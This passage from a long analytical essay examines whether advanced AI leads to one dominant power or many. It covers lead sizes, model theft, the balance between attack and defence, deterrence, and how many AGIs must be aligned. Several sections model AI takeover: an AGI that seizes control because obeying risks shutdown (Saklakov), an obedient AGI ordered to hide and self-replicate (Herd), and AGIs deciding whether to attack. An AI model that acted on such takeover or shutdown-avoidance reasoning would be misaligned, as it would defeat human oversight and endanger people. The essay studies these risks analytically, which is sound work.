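| 3 months later | About 180 times | 3 months |
| 6 months later | About 19,500 times | Nearly 6 months |

If the rival has to build its own research AI, it will do so three months after the leader, and by then it will be about 180 times behind. If the leader sells its research AI to everyone, or the faster progress comes from published ideas, the rival stays 1.7 times behind. A decisive lead therefore depends on how fast progress is and on whether only the leader has the AI that speeds it up. Capability in the table is also a single number, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and being 180 times ahead on that measure would not make a country 180 times as strong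 in a war.

Kokotajlo still thought a single winner would probably emerge if one company did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if it could control that government through lobbying and other political influence.

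### Would rivals one step behind be helpless?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even the winner of a race might not be able to dominate the losers. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to expect some level at which AI can defeat everyone with weaker AI, including those only one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader might instead need to reach level 30 while its rivals are still at level 15. An AI that would overwhelm today's armies might fail against armies with almost the same AI.

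Research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Better designs do not help much until factories can build them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The leader might also need to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, which would take a much larger advantage than winning a conventional battle.

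How reassuring this is depends on the speed of progress. If each level is one doubling, moving up fifteen levels takes five years when capability doubles every four months, but only six months when it doubles every 12 days.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make AI harder to control. A country has a decisive advantage only if its leaders control the AI, and very fast progress would leave them less time to make it safe. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but not a reason to expect several centres of power to survive, because an AI that escaped human control might take over by itself.

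They use invented payoffs to show how their argument changes a government's choice between racing and holding back:

| What the two countries do | Payoff to us on the usual view | Payoff to us after their changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only we race | 4 | 3 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

On the usual view, racing is better whatever the other country does. After the changes, a government gains nothing by racing if it expects the other country to hold back. But it still does better by racing if it expects the other country to race, so racing is never the worse choice in this table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore also depends on their claim that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. They think this is realistic because neither the United States nor China was yet in a full race when they wrote.

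### How followers catch up

The quickest way to close a gap is to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest can stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take much longer than a few months. If a spy steals a model that the leader finished two months ago, a 12-month lead shrinks to about two months.

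If a rival steals the leader's model, the lead may still grow again, because the rival doesn't get the leader's chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only a tenth as many copies and experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

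A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a better model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than rediscovering everything, which is one reason catching up may be easier than moving ahead. Anthropic calls the practice a "distillation attack" when Chinese companies use it, and wants the US government to disrupt it and tighten export controls on chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but its account of distillation could still be correct. Distillation works only while outsiders can use the leader's model, so a company could prevent it by no longer selling access to its best AI.

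Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that such leaks would almost stop once AI replaced human researchers, since no person would know the important secrets. The commenter thought even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But an AI that held all of a company's research knowledge would be far more valuable to steal than anything one employee could remember.

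Physical limits can slow the leader too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), of which OpenAI has about 1.7 million. If OpenAI acquired all the rest, its computing power would grow about 12-fold, but it could do this only once. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so producing chips much faster would require large changes in the economy. With better software, the leader could keep improving its AI for a while without more chips, but it would still have to build any new weapons it wanted. The delay would give rivals time to catch up or to sabotage the project.

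### The gaps that outsiders could measure in late 2026

The leading American companies' models scored close together on public tests. In late 2026, the blogger Zvi reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61.

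The lead on that second index had changed during the autumn. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score, 53, on 7 September, when it announced version 4.3 of the index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. If Artificial Analysis scored all these models in the same way, the best score rose by 12 points in about three months, and a three-point lead equalled about three weeks of progress at that rate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by comparison, rivals were three to nine months behind the leader.

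Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi said in September that its new model scored 46.3 on the same index, more than 11 points below Opus 5.5. Zvi later described the gap between open and closed models as "very large" and said that no open model had yet reached Fable's class. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese developer. So the three leading American companies were close together, but developers with less computing power were not keeping up.

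The real gaps may be larger, because outsiders can test only what companies release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that models like ChatGPT and Claude spend months in internal use before release. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, one after two months of internal use and the other after five. The second company had that capability three months earlier, and its internal models may still be three months ahead. As AI becomes better at research, companies will also have more reason to keep it for themselves instead of selling it to competitors.

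In Forethought's newsletter, James Tillman describes another hidden advantage. Early reasoning models did better on a task when given more computing power, but only up to about the most they had used per task in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that point. A company could therefore use 100 or 10,000 times as much computing power on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. Outsiders would not know how well this worked, because they do not know how much computing power the model used per task in training. The companies with the most chips would benefit most.

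### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The table of widening gaps assumed that AI made research ten times faster, but the evidence from 2026 falls well short of that. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

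OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

Outside evidence suggests that more activity does not always produce much more progress. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. The study covered software in general rather than AI research specifically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering,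 but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Even if AI does a large share of the work, the overall gain is modest when people remain slow at the rest. If AI did 26 per cent of a company's research instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90 per cent of the total time, including time spent waiting for experiments. But AI's share at Anthropic rose quickly in six months, so figures from August are weak evidence of how long the remaining bottlenecks will last.

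### Ways to limit a leader

Governments could require outside oversight of the leading projects, which is one of Forethought's recommendations for preventing coups. Inspectors who could test internal models would learn how far ahead those models were of the public ones, and how much research AI was doing. To reduce a lead, they would also need the power to act on what they found.

Forethought also wants AI projects to share their best systems with several other parties. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making a leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, which would serve the same purpose. In the table of widening gaps, a rival that could buy the leader's research AI immediately would stay 1.7 times behind instead of falling 180 times behind. The leader's terms of sale would have to let rivals use the model for AI research, because access only to a chatbot would not help them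 keep up. Forethought also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would help keep those rivals in business.

A more precise rule could require a company to sell any model trained with up to a tenth of the effective computing power behind its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as chips, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles it. Customers would be about a year behind if the company's effective computing power grew tenfold every year, and about a month behind if it grew tenfold every month. At the monthly rate, a rule requiring companies to release models within six months would work much less well, because the leader could get a million times ahead in effective computing power in that time.

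Regulators would struggle to enforce this rule without inspectors inside the company, because its algorithms are among its most valuable secrets. A company could also obey the rule and still gain an advantage by giving its own researchers far more computing power per task than customers could afford. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wrong and a rival one step behind is helpless, a limit of one-tenth would allow the leader too large an advantage.

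## Does advanced AI favour attack or defence?

Keeping rivals one step behind the leader protects them only if they are close enough to survive an attack, which depends on how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders. If one attacker can do damage that no defender can prevent or survive, each additional actor with the technology adds risk, even if they are all evenly matched.

Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of launching such an attack, through malice, error or loss of control. With five holders, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 40 per cent, and with 50 holders it is over 99 per cent. If defenders could stop 99 attacks out of 100, the chance of a successful attack with 50 holders would fall to about 5 per cent. Someone who expects attack to win therefore has reason to want very few projects, but could welcome many if they expected defence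 to be this strong.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example in which a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defence. The balance is 3:1, which favours the defender.

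The balance between attack and defence depends on who is attacking whom and what the attacker wants. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* illustrates this with invented countries of plains, mountains and coasts, where an army that could easily cross a plain might struggle in the mountains. AI might make it easier to steal a company's files without making it easier to conquer a country.

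The political scientist Robert Jervis made the balance between attack and defence central to his 1978 account of the security dilemma, which arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise his argument, the dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier, with states feeling more threatened and becoming more willing to strike first. If defence is easy, a state that sees its neighbour arming can wait to find out what the neighbour intends.

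The dilemma is also worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is a particular problem with AI. A government might train a system to find flaws in its own software, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such tools may also help attackers find flaws to exploit. A rival cannot easily tell which use the government intends.

Jervis also counted the advantage of moving first as part of the balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe follow later writers who treat it separately, because a state might have reason to strike first even when attacking takes a lot of resources. For example, it might expect to lose its weapons if it waits.

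*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a shift towards attack does not always make states worse off. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily on deterrence and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and cause small losses. This ranking would not hold for a weapon that killed most of the population, since even a quick war would cause huge losses.

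### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Suppose a country can afford to build a wall along only half its border. An invader can go round the wall, so it adds little safety. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through it. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

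They find the same pattern in a model of cyberattacks. An attacker and a defender both search a computer system for flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses. If the system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then

expected usable flaws = attacker's effort × (N − defender's effort) / N,

where neither side's effort can exceed N. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

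| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the two sides search so little that they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. As they search more, the defender finds most of what the attacker finds, and further effort leaves the attacker with fewer. Better search tools have the same effect as extra effort. If both sides start with an effort of 1 and AI makes them five times as productive, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to use rises from 0.9 to 2.5. If AI makes them ten times as productive, that number falls to zero.

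The defender gets this benefit only if it uses the tools. An attacker at 10 facing a defender still at 1 can expect nine usable flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects to relying on the long-run result for this reason, and focuses on organisations that are slow to adopt new security technology. A small hospital, for example, may stay near the top of the table long after a large bank has reached the bottom.

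The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New flaws help the attacker, since a company that repairs nine old flaws is no safer if its AI coding assistant introduces nine new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify the conditions that produce this pattern in other kinds of conflict. The most important are that the defender can cover every point of attack if it spends enough, and that an attack on a fully covered point fails. They think drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile attacks probably do not. They leave attacks with pathogens for future work.

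A superintelligence might find new kinds of attack, which would increase N in the model. If both sides' effort is 10 and N rises from 10 to 20, the attacker goes from no usable flaws to five. The defender might also use a superintelligence to redesign its systems with far fewer flaws, so we cannot tell from the model who would win. The model does show that a defender's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it could stop unknown ones.

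### What the cyber results of 2025 and 2026 show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not say whether a new trend had begun.

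GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences. A newer version of Mythos then completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. These results show that AI has become much better at attacking, but not that attackers have gained on defenders, because nobody was using comparable AI to defend the simulated networks.

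The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems. But we can't infer from one successful intrusion how often such attacks fail, or what it would have cost to prevent this one.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) directly compared attack and defence in contests where AI agents attacked live opponents and defended their own machines. The contests penalised defenders for letting their services stop. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the services available, they found no statistically significant difference between the attackers' and defenders' success rates. They call this near-parity, but a test with too few contests could miss a real difference.

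These contests put attackers and defenders under the same constraints, which is rare in practice. An attacker can try again after a hundred failures, while a hospital has to test a patch before installing it in case it shuts down something important. *Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges such arguments for an attacker's advantage but concludes from its results that the advantage is not inevitable.

AI can also repair software. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61 per cent of them.

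Suppose an attacker used an equally good system on the same code after those repairs. If the attacker found flaws independently of the defender, they could use about 30 per cent of the original flaws (0.77 × 0.39). If they found exactly the same flaws as the defender, they could use only the 16 per cent that the defender had found but not repaired. In either case, an attacker might need only one flaw. The update points out, however, that attackers usually have to take several steps after getting in, and defenders have a chance to notice each step.

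Some attacks cost far less than defending against them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in the fixes they submit to software projects. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences detected only about 62 per cent of the attacks. That ratio applies only to this kind of attack. According to the paper, defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, but attackers can manipulate the defending AI too.

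Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by releasing some models in stages. In May 2026, OpenAI offered a limited preview of its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of usable flaws falls from 2.5 to 1 if defenders use such a head start to raise their effort from 5 to 8 while attackers' effort stays at 5.

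Defenders' head start ends when attackers steal the model or obtain one as good from a less careful developer. It helps most those organisations that can repair their systems quickly, which are often already the best protected. It also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender. A company might include American banks but leave out a foreign government that has just as much reason to protect its power stations.

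### Why defence is slower in biology

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology already favours attack and that AI may increase this advantage. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) rate biology as strongly favouring attack and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it, though they call these ratings speculative.

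Defence is slower mainly because people cannot copy a vaccine the way they copy a software patch. Researchers must test it for safety, factories must make billions of doses, and health workers must persuade people to take it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until that December. An AI that could design a vaccine in an hour would shorten that delay very little.

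A disease keeps spreading while a vaccine is being developed. Suppose AI helped cut the time from discovery to vaccination to 14 weeks, which would be a remarkable improvement. If cases doubled every week and nothing else slowed the disease, they could still multiply about 16,000-fold before the first injections. This is why advocates of defensive acceleration want air filters and similar equipment in place before an outbreak.

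Biological attacks also face obstacles that cyberattacks do not. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can refuse to sell to suspicious customers. Trials that compare people working with and without an AI assistant can show how much AI reduces the need for practical skill. These trials measure only the attacker's side, so to estimate the balance, researchers would also have to measure how much AI helps health services detect an outbreak and protect people from it.

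### One undefended field may be enough

Barten and Martin argue that defences in separate fields can fail as a whole, even if each imperfect layer is meant to cover gaps in the others. If an attacker can win everything by succeeding in one field, strong defences elsewhere do not help. For example, if defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding in each of ten independent fields, and losing any one would be fatal, their chance of holding in all ten is only about 60 per cent.

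This limits what anyone can infer from good results in cybersecurity. Even if AI eventually made most software secure, a superintelligence might attack through biology, persuasion or a weapon nobody has imagined. But AISI's results don't show that a superintelligence would win. They measure how today's models perform against targets that people designed, and defenders would also gain from more capable AI.

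Defenders also have to obey the law. Barten and Martin point out that a private security company may have few legal powers outside its clients' systems. Police can usually act only after someone breaks the law in their territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. An attacking AI, by contrast, can steal money and break into any computer it can reach. But lawful defenders can ask governments and the public for help, and they can work openly, which makes it easier to install protective equipment across a whole country.

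### When an attack does not pay

Defenders need not stop every attack if they can make attacking a bad bet. Naci Cankaya (2026), in *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma*, argues that societies can do this without a single ruler to enforce the peace. They can make detection more likely, increase the penalty, or stop attackers before they benefit. An attack does not pay when

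chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and the penalty for being caught is 50. Defenders must then detect more than 67 per cent of attacks to deter the attacker. If the penalty is 300, they need to detect just over 25 per cent.

Attacks that take more steps are therefore easier to deter. If defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step, they will catch about 27 per cent of three-step attacks, which is enough to deter an attacker facing the larger penalty. An attacker facing the smaller penalty would be deterred only if the attack took at least 11 steps.

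Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) describes a system for a similar kind of opponent, one who will cheat but does not want to be caught. Suppose two companies want to compute something from their private data without revealing it to each other. One prepares ten scrambled copies of the program, and the other opens nine at random to check them. If the first company tampers with one copy, it has only a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection. This takes much less computation than making cheating impossible, and works well when a scandal would badly hurt the company.

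But the inequality assumes that defenders detect an attack early enough to deny the attacker any gain. If the attacker keeps its gain even when caught, then with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 300, defenders must detect more than a third of attacks to deter it. With a penalty of 50, even certain detection would not deter it.

A superintelligence might weaken deterrence by enabling attacks that kill the defenders and leave nobody able to punish the attacker. If the attacker values permanent control of the world at 10,000, a penalty of 300 deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds 97 per cent. If the attacker can hide from or defeat anyone who tries to punish it, the penalty is zero, and detection helps only if someone can stop the attack before it is complete. Defenders also cannot learn from an attack that kills them, whereas banks can improve their security after a robbery.

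Nuclear deterrence suggests that countries can coexist without being able to stop every attack, as long as an attacker expects retaliation. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to remove the threat of retaliation. For instance, states can keep their missile control systems completely disconnected from outside networks. An AI that tried to physically destroy every missile would have to finish before the other side noticed.

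Others think AI might find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, say the question is whether AI will give states this ability. If it does, a state that cannot stop an attack will also be unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation would also be a weak threat against an AI acting for itself, because it might have copies in many places and no cities to protect.

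### Would many obedient AIs attack one another?

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, doubts that deterrence would last even if alignment succeeded. In *If We Solve Alignment, Do We Die Anyway?* (2024), he supposes that developers learn to make AGI that reliably follows orders, but that nobody uses the first one to stop all the others, perhaps because its owners are too cautious or fear a nuclear war. More and more people then gain control of AGIs that can improve themselves.

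Eventually, one of these people orders an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and become more capable until it can take over. It might build underground or in space to avoid detection. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round. Players in a repeated game have a reason to cooperate because others can punish a cheat in the next round, but in Herd's version the first successful attack ends the game.

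Several people discussing his post doubted that attack would be so strong. One thought biotechnology was the closest real example and saw no reason to expect the same in every other field. Another argued that the AIs would foresee a disaster and warn their owners against starting one. Such warnings would help only if owners listened, and an owner who expected someone else to attack might ignore them.

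Hiding is also less useful if everyone else keeps growing. Suppose a secret project starts with a thousandth as many resources as the rest of the world and doubles them every month. It catches up in about 11 months if the rest of the world doubles its resources once a year, but never catches up if the rest of the world also doubles every month. So the danger depends on whether a hidden AI can grow faster than AIs that have open access to the world's factories and power stations. A hidden project might grow faster because it ignores laws and safety rules, but it also has to gather materials and energy without being noticed.

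Another commenter thought the argument contradicted itself. If the first attack wins, one AGI can prevent all others from being built, so a pivotal act cannot be as difficult as Herd suggests. Herd replied that a successful act could still be very difficult and bloody, and that careful AGI owners might put it off until someone worse did it.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity might survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to control a superhuman AGI would see the danger, agree to a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits so that other governments would support it. His argument therefore opposes letting the number of powers keep growing more than it opposes any multipolar world.

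### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Governments can negotiate with a few rival governments, but not with everyone who might want to cause a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

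His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If bombs had been easy to make, governments could not have kept the method secret forever or removed all the glass and metal from the world, and a few people would have destroyed cities.

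Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has these features:

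- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people and groups willing to destroy civilisation the apocalyptic residual. Suppose one person in a million belongs to it. If only 10,000 people have the skills to use a weapon, the expected number willing to use it is 0.01. If AI gives those skills to 100 million people, the expected number is 100. AI raises the number without changing anyone's motives. The threat of punishment will not deter these people, since they are willing to accept the punishment.

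Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not include a date for the first black ball or a claim that AI will produce one. A vulnerability can also end if someone invents an affordable defence, as good enough protection against pathogens might do in biology.

If the hypothesis is true, Bostrom thinks a general solution would require much stronger policing and global governance, possibly including real-time surveillance of everyone. Several powers could each police their own territory, but a single failure by any of them might be catastrophic. If each of 190 states had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of missing a fatal attack, the chance of at least one failure would be about 17 per cent a year. A world government might have fewer gaps in its policing, but it would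 carry the dangers of any singleton.

Narrower controls could protect against some dangers without a world government. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so fewer laboratories would need their own synthesis machines. Rival states could accept the same rules for these companies and remain independent. But the states would first have to know which materials and services were dangerous, and a superintelligence might find a method that used none of them.

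## How many systems must be safe, and do they fail together?

The 17 per cent figure for 190 states depends on the assumptions that a single failure anywhere is fatal and that states fail independently. Anyone who asks how many superintelligences would be safest has to make similar assumptions about AI systems, and different assumptions can lead to opposite answers.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned, so people will have some powerful advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this second world is probably safer. A "critical mass" of aligned systems might protect humanity, and even without one, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small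 states do. They accept that the AGIs might fight one another for a long time and kill people as bystanders.

People's chance of survival depends heavily on what share of the systems must be aligned. Suppose there are 100 systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If people survive when at least 5 per cent of the systems are aligned, their chance is 98 per cent. If at least 20 per cent must be aligned, it falls to 0.2 per cent. With a large number of systems, the aligned share will be close to 10 per cent, which helps only if 10 per cent is enough for survival.

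Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that humanity might become safer with every AGI added. This is not true if people need at least 20 per cent of the systems to be aligned to be safe. Their chance of safety then rises from 10 per cent with one system to 41 per cent with five, but falls to 26 per cent with ten, because two of the ten now have to be aligned.

### Three ways to combine the risks

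Suppose there are n systems, each with a chance p of being safe. Three simple cases show how much n can matter.

If each of n systems has a chance p of being safe, the chance of a good outcome depends on how many must be safe and whether they fail together. If one unsafe system can destroy everyone, all of them must be safe, and the chance of that is pⁿ when they fail independently. If one safe system can protect everyone from the rest, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, again assuming independence. If the systems are so alike that all are safe or none is, the chance is p in both cases, however many systems there are.

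| Case | 1 system | 5 systems | 10 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system must be safe, p = 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| One safe system is enough, p = 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| All share the same fate, p = 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All share the same fate, p = 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Two people can therefore agree about how hard alignment is and still disagree widely about humanity's chances. If both think each of five systems independently has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the one who thinks all five must be safe will put humanity's chance at 3 per cent, while the one who thinks a single safe system is enough will put it at 97 per cent.

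Shared flaws raise the overall chance of safety if every system must be safe, but lower it if only one must be. If all of ten systems must be safe and each has a 90 per cent chance, the overall chance is 35 per cent if they fail independently and 90 per cent if they fail together. If only one of the ten must be safe and each has a 10 per cent chance, the overall chance falls from 65 per cent to 10 per cent if they fail together. Supporters of mutual checks therefore have much more reason to worry about similar systems than people who think one bad system can overwhelm the rest.

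*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a version of the argument that every system must be safe. Its main model has a single AGI. If the AGI values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the previous period's, and people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, obeying is worth about 50 periods of reward. Seizing control is worth 99, minus whatever the AGI loses in the takeover, so it gains by taking over unless that loss exceeds about 49 periods of reward.

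Saklakov conjectures that in a world with several AGIs, peace probably requires that none of them stands to gain from a takeover, because a single attacker could draw the others into a conflict. Saklakov's model of one AGI assumes that every attempted takeover succeeds, whereas supporters of mutual checks expect other AGIs to stop some attempts. The conjecture may be right, but it needs separate evidence that the others could not stop the attacker.

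### Whose safety work matters most?

Economists have studied similar cases as problems of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of people's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examines two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only as much protection as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when many people try to win one prize that would benefit them all.

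Hirshleifer showed that people contribute too little under the usual rule. The shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who neglects their own link loses protection along with everyone else, and larger under the best-shot rule, because each person can hope that someone else will do the work. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions.

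If AI safety is a weakest-link problem, a developer who understands the danger has good reason to match the others' precautions. But it gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful developer, so a developer who doubts the danger can determine how careful everyone is. If AI safety is a best-shot problem, each developer may wait for another to build the system that protects them all. Governments or donors might then have to pay for it.

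The two cases also lead to different priorities. Suppose five developers' systems must all be safe. Four developers each have a 95 per cent chance of success and the fifth has a 50 per cent chance, so the overall chance is 41 per cent. Raising the fifth developer's chance to 70 per cent would increase the overall chance to 57 per cent, while making one of the other four certain to succeed would increase it only to 43 per cent. A government should therefore spend its money on minimum standards and on inspecting the worst developer.

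Now suppose one safe system is enough. If the best developer has a 30 per cent chance of building one and the other four have 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43 per cent. Adding 20 percentage points to the best developer's chance would raise this to 59 per cent, while adding them to one of the others would raise it to 55 per cent. The money is best spent on the best developer, but a second serious attempt is almost as valuable if it would fail for different reasons.

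If all five developers use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, making one company more careful may achieve little. A funder could instead improve the shared method or pay some developers to try another. Suppose the shared method has a 30 per cent chance of working, and some developers switch to an independent method with the same chance. The chance of success rises from 30 to 51 per cent if one safe system is enough, but falls to 9 per cent if every system must be safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise part of this problem when they say that more varied AGIs could be harder to align using a single strategy.

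### How the number of rivals affects who attacks

The cases above take the number of surviving systems as given, but most of the draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein is about how many will survive. In their simplest model, the leader wins if it can attack before the follower has caught up and prepared a defence. The leader is therefore certain to win if either catching up or preparing a defence takes longer than the attack. People who cannot estimate these three times in days can still estimate which is likely to be longest. In the draft's illustration, there is a 92 per cent chance that the attack is not the longest. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92 per cent, because the leader might also win in the remaining cases.

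In a more elaborate version, each AGI decides whether attacking is worth the risk. If the leader values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 30, it will attack when its chance of winning is above about 14 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade reduces the value of a failed attack to −60, that threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders almost always to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

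An AGI that does not know whether it is ahead has another reason to hold back. If it prepares an attack but is actually behind, the leader may strike it while it has no defence. The draft therefore recommends keeping AGIs uncertain about one another's progress. This would be hard to combine with the inspections and published test results that other people want. The recommendation also assumes that the AGIs cannot settle their differences by bargaining.

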